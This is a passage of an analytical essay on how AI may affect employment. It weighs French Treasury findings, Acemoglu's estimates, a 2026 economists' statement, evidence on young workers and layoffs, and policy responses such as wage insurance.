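The sceptics first point to history. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment*, a French Treasury study (Chopard, Cotet and colleagues, 2026), cites a review of four decades of research which found that new technology had created more jobs than it destroyed. It also cites a finding by the American economist David Autor and colleagues that 60% of today's workers have jobs that did not exist in 1940. The mass job losses that many people inferred from Frey and Osborne's 47% figure have not happened.

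Autor's figure covers about eighty years, nearly two working lifetimes, so it shows that new occupations appear, but not that they appear fast enough for someone who loses her job at fifty. The Treasury's economists cite simulations by L. Bocquet for the French Council of Economic Analysis, in which workers' slow movement between jobs reduced the economic benefit of robots in France by 40%. This supports what Attali said in 2017 about the transition.

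Optimists about automation often cite bank tellers. Cash machines took over one of the tellers' tasks, which made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches and kept hiring. The optimists usually leave out that the number of tellers in the United States fell once customers could bank by phone and needed branches less.

How much extra demand cheaper production brings depends on the customers. Economists measure this by the price elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. Take the ten workers from the earlier example again, with a machine doing 30% of their work and prices falling by 30%:

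workers needed = 10 × 0.7^(1 − elasticity)

The firm needs 8.4 people if the elasticity is 0.5, all ten if it is 1, and about twelve if it is 1.5. Chopard and colleagues reproduce estimates from an OpenAI report that put the elasticity close to zero for firefighters and chief executives and above 1 for software developers and graphic designers. On this reasoning, graphic designers should gain from AI, but Goldman Sachs sees AI hurting jobs in graphic design, as Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). Both can be right if customers want many more images but make them without a designer. The formula applies only if people still do 70% of the work on every extra order, which Attali doubts.

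The sceptics' second argument is that firms adopt technology slowly. In February 2026 a small research firm, Citrini, alarmed financial markets with a scenario in which AI ends most white-collar employment by 2028. Chicago Booth's *Are We Facing an AI Nightmare?* calls this too pessimistic, because inertia slows change outside a few sectors such as software. American telephone companies, for example, could have automated their exchanges in the 1920s, but human operators kept working for decades. According to the Treasury study, about 20% of firms in the European Union used AI in 2025. The share in France was 18%, ranging from 59% in information and communications to 9% in construction. But the French share had risen by eight percentage points in a year, and at that pace half of French firms would be using AI by 2029.

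Finally, there may be too few workers. Verdugo (2025), in *L'IA et l'emploi*, argues that over the coming decades industrial countries are more at risk of recruitment difficulties, caused by falling birth rates, than of the end of work. Cette and Chaney (2024), in *Intelligence artificielle*, discuss both the fear of mass job losses and the hope that AI will end the long slowdown in labour productivity, which matters more when each worker has to support more pensioners. Both points are sound for the economy as a whole. But a shortage of nurses helps a translator only if she is able and willing to become a nurse. Birth rates also take decades to affect the workforce, while Attali fears what AI will do in a few years.

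### Acemoglu's two numbers

Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who shared the Nobel prize in 2024, has supplied figures for both sides of the debate. A paper on the debate from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, places him in the "patient" camp rather than the "alarmed" one. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*, reports that in June 2026 Acemoglu still expected AI to raise total factor productivity (the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital) by only about 0.55% over ten years.

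The estimate comes from his paper *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), and most of it is one multiplication. AI could do or help with about 20% of the work in the American economy. Within ten years, employers would find it worth using for 23% of that, which leaves 4.6% of all tasks. On these tasks it would save 27% of labour costs, and labour makes up about 57% of the total cost:

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 ≈ 0.007

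That is 0.7%, which Acemoglu reduced to 0.55% because the experiments behind the 27% had tested fairly easy tasks. Transformer's *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs* quotes him as saying in late 2024 that AI would take over or heavily aid about 5% of jobs. He was probably rounding the 4.6%, which is a share of tasks, not jobs.

The inputs are dated. The 23% comes from a study of image recognition, and the experiments used early language models. Clara Shih, a former AI executive at Salesforce and Meta, told CBS's *60 Minutes* in October 2026 that one to three people working with AI agents can now build software that once took dozens. Transformer also reports that some economists object to treating AI as a single shock, like the steam engine, because it keeps improving.

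CBS also reported a darker warning from Acemoglu, that unemployment could triple within a decade on the present course, according to *CBS News Says AI's Pace of Change Outstrips Anything in Modern Memory* (2026). He was describing the worst case for the United States if nobody does anything, according to *Un éminent économiste met en garde que l'IA pourrait tripler le chômage*, on the French site Developpez. American unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (December 2026). Three times that is 12%, which is higher than the 10% peak after the 2008 financial crisis and would mean about 20 million people looking for work instead of 7 million.

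High unemployment can accompany small productivity gains. Acemoglu and the economist Pascual Restrepo have long warned about "so-so" technologies, which are good enough to replace workers but too poor to raise productivity much. One example is an automated phone line that replaces a call centre and annoys its customers.

But the two numbers are inconsistent. If AI took over the full 4.6% of tasks and nobody who lost work found another job, unemployment would rise by less than five points, to below 9%. It would reach 12% only with far more automation than in Acemoglu's central estimate, or with a recession as well.

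### The statement of July 2026

On 13 July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, published a short statement called "We Must Act Now". Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) reports that nearly 2,000 people had signed by 15 July, including Paul Krugman from the left and Tyler Cowen from the right. The signatories say that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years" and could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time. They list large-scale job displacement among the risks and major gains in living standards among the opportunities.

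Both predictions are conditional and the statement gives no figures for jobs, which helps explain how people who disagree about so much could sign it. Tom Cunningham, one of the four organisers, described the situation as "driving in the fog" in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). Another organiser, Anton Korinek, who is on leave from the University of Virginia to work at the AI company Anthropic, said that societies had decades to adapt to steam, electricity and computers but may have only a few years to adapt to AI. Attali made almost the same argument in his August column, but the signatories did not endorse his list of doomed professions or his figures.

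John Cochrane of Stanford's Hoover Institution scornfully objected that policymakers were being told to act "before they have any idea what they're doing", and was glad that nobody had tried to steer the steam engine. Acemoglu, who signed, replied that the current pursuit of artificial general intelligence is in effect a plan to displace people from meaningful work, so someone has to redirect it. Cochrane has a point about the vagueness, but his example is less convincing, because governments did eventually respond to steam with factory laws and schools, after decades of misery for workers.

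In a 2026 study for the credit insurer Coface, the French economist Axelle Arquié and two colleagues estimate that generative AI puts 3.8% of the work done in France at risk of automation today, and 16.3% within two to five years. If companies widely adopt AI agents, which carry out a series of tasks by themselves, machines could do more than 30% of the tasks in over 40% of occupations. The Treasury's economists use the study for a scenario in which machines replace mainly skilled workers, as Attali predicts.

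These figures are again shares of tasks. If employers automated all of the 16.3%, which is the upper limit, output would have to grow by 19.5% to keep everyone in work (1 ÷ 0.837 = 1.195). That is 3.6% a year over five years, or 9.3% a year over two. The French economy usually grows by about 1% a year. So if Arquié's later figure is right and firms automate quickly, some displacement is hard to avoid.

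### What researchers can measure so far

Researchers usually score how exposed each occupation is to AI, then compare how employment has changed in exposed occupations and in others since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. If employment falls from 100 to 95 in exposed occupations and rises from 100 to 103 in the others, the estimated effect is the eight-point gap.

That comparison cannot measure the total effect. If three of the five people who left exposed occupations took jobs in the others, the gap would still be eight points, even though only two had stopped working. If AI affected both groups equally, the gap would be zero.

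The result also depends on which measure of exposure to AI is used. Chopard and colleagues report that Eckhardt and Goldschlag (2025) tested five measures on the same American unemployment data. Only two showed a statistically significant rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers, of just 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points.

The Treasury's economists list five recent studies of AI's effect on total employment. Three found no effect, one on Europe found no effect or a small gain, and one on Britain found a loss. Most found no loss partly because firms that adopt AI tend to sell more and create more jobs than they cut, though sometimes at the expense of competitors. Productive firms also adopt AI earlier, so they might have grown anyway. Chopard and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet determine the total effect, because too little time has passed and too few firms use AI. Their conclusion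 is consistent with either no effect or a large effect that has hardly begun.

Their evidence on occupations partly contradicts Attali's order of risk. They reproduce a French ranking by the economist Antonin Bergeaud that puts telemarketers among the workers AI could most easily replace. Legal experts and architects are also highly exposed, but AI mostly complements their work. The study lists accountants both as an occupation that AI could replace and as one that survived office software. An American survey of nearly 200 economists, AI professionals and forecasters, described in HCAMag's *A.I. could push 10 million Americans out of the work force*, also lists clerks, data entry workers, customer service staff and assemblers as most at risk. These occupations are closer to the jobs that worried Attali least in 2018.

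### The young wait longer

The clearest signs of harm to employment are among people starting their careers. Erik Brynjolfsson, who helped organise the July statement, and two colleagues found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations fell by 16% relative to other workers between November 2022 and July 2025. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) found that American firms that had adopted AI employed fewer juniors, with no change for senior staff. A Danish study covering 2023 and 2024 found no effect on juniors.

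In France, employment in IT and information services fell by 3.0% between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. The drop among people under 30 would alone have lowered it by 3.8%, but employment of older workers rose slightly. Unemployment among 15-to-24-year-olds across the whole economy rose from 19.1% to 21.1% in the year to early 2026. The national statistics institute, INSEE, did not establish that AI was the cause. The economy was also weak, young people more often hold the temporary contracts that firms end first, and the state had cut its subsidies for hiring apprentices in 2025.

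Still, AI is a plausible part of the explanation. Beginners do much of the rule-bound work that software handles well, and they learn the trade by doing it. Kim Herlihy, a trial lawyer in Ohio, told CBS that she has an AI version of herself criticise her opening statements. She also said AI will never deliver one to a jury. She is probably right, but in another firm a junior colleague might have listened to those rehearsals and learned from them. Firms that stop hiring juniors may run short of experienced people ten years later.

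With AI, the early damage seems to fall on newcomers, and people who already have jobs are mostly keeping them. This would be an unusual pattern. James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross, in *Answering the Call of Automation* (2024), studied what happened when the American company AT&T replaced its telephone operators with mechanical switching. The existing operators suffered most, and ten years later they were more likely to be in worse-paid work or to have stopped working. Young women who would once have become operators found other jobs, many as secretaries.

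### American jobs that nobody lost

Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 American layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 to October 2026, according to the Fortune article. That is about 5,000 a month, compared with the roughly 1.7 million people American employers normally dismiss each month. In CBS News' *Artificial intelligence and the future of work*, correspondent Jon Wertheim says that AI is the reason companies have cited most often for layoffs in 2026, but firms never publicly explain most layoffs.

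Companies' explanations are not reliable either. The Treasury study mentions a survey of 1,000 American business leaders in which 59% admitted using AI to explain hiring freezes. Shareholders would rather hear that a company is investing in AI than that it hired too many people in 2021. Goldman also estimates that building data centres has raised construction employment 319,000 above its trend. That is more than all the layoffs blamed on AI, though few of the designers who were laid off will have moved into construction.

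Layoff figures don't include the jobs that firms never offer. A company with 100 accountants, for example, might lose ten every year and replace them with ten graduates. If AI leads it to hire only four a year, it will have 82 accountants after three years without having dismissed anyone. The eighteen graduates it would otherwise have hired do not appear in layoff figures. They count as unemployed only if they have no work and are looking for some. A graduate who takes a job in a café counts as employed, and one who stays at university without looking for work is outside the labour force.

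The Burning Glass Institute, a research group that studies the labour market, and RAISE US found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict, as Axios reported in *1m+ missing jobs* (November 2026). White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. They attribute the shortfall to people firms never hired and name AI as a possible cause.

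It is the most worrying American figure and one of the least certain, because it depends on a trend line fitted to the years before 2020. Firms hired heavily in 2021 and 2022, then faced higher interest rates. The decline also began only five months after ChatGPT appeared, too early for many firms to have reorganised their work around it. AI is a more convincing explanation for the continued low hiring than for the initial fall.

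Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, wrote in July 2026 that he did not see a significant impact of AI on the American labour market, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*. But the Treasury's economists include a 2026 study he wrote with Maxim Massenkoff among the studies they cite as evidence of weaker employment among the young. The two findings are compatible because young graduates in exposed occupations are a small part of the workforce.

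### Work in smaller pieces

The sociologist Antonio Casilli argues that AI does more to make work precarious than to destroy it. In *En attendant les robots* (2019), he describes the people who label images, transcribe speech and correct the output of software that its makers present as automatic. Platforms divide this work into tiny tasks and pay workers by the task, often in poor countries and without an employment contract. Casilli and his colleagues estimated in 2019 that about 15,000 people in France did such tasks weekly and about 260,000 did them occasionally.

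Those numbers are small compared with the 30 million people in work, and they date from before ChatGPT. But the work has since come to require more skill. CBS showed Americans teaching AI what they had learned over their careers. Of all these researchers, Casilli comes closest to describing what Attali calls proletarianisation, and the employment studies offer little evidence on it.

### Insurance, training or a different kind of AI

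Acemoglu and Autor discussed wage insurance on the comedian Jon Stewart's programme in April 2026 (transcript in the Singju Post, 2026). When someone loses a job and takes a worse-paid one, the insurance pays part of the difference for a time. If a worker earned 4,000 dollars a month and now earns 3,000, insurance that covers half the loss pays 500 dollars a month. The United States ran such a scheme for workers over 50 who had lost jobs to foreign trade, with a limit of 10,000 dollars over two years.

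The evolution contract pays people while they search and train, whereas wage insurance pays them once they have found a job. Insurance is much cheaper and rewards taking a job quickly, but it is useless where there are no jobs. Carnegie's paper recommends designing and piloting both wage insurance and applied training, and collecting better data on how AI is affecting work. Piloting the schemes first seems wiser than Attali's "massive training", given how slowly training helped French job seekers.

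The French Treasury's economists also want more training, especially for workers who would find it hardest to change occupation. France already plans to train 15 million professionals in AI by 2030, about half of everyone in work. Most would learn to use AI in their current jobs. Attali wants to prepare people for jobs that AI will not replace. The Treasury's economists also want French firms to adopt AI faster, because otherwise foreign competitors will take their customers. Slowing AI down in one country could therefore lead to job losses there, which may be why Attali insists on a global charter.

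Acemoglu wants to change what companies build. With Andrea Manera and Restrepo, he estimated in 2020 that the United States taxed labour at more than 25% and software and equipment at about 5%, so a firm could gain by replacing a worker even when the machine was no better. The United States could even out those rates without a world government. Attali preferred to tax the people who profit from robots, which would raise money but do less to change an employer's choice between a person and a machine. Acemoglu and Autor also discussed property rights over data, which could oblige AI companies to pay translators and journalists for the text used to train their models. Even a billion dollars a year, divided among millions of writers, would come to a few hundred dollars each at most.

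None of this does much for the graduate the accountancy firm did not hire, because she has no former wage to insure and has just finished her training. Under Attali's original plan, anyone looking for work would qualify for an evolution contract, so she could sign one straight away. Her coach would still have to find a firm willing to take on a beginner.
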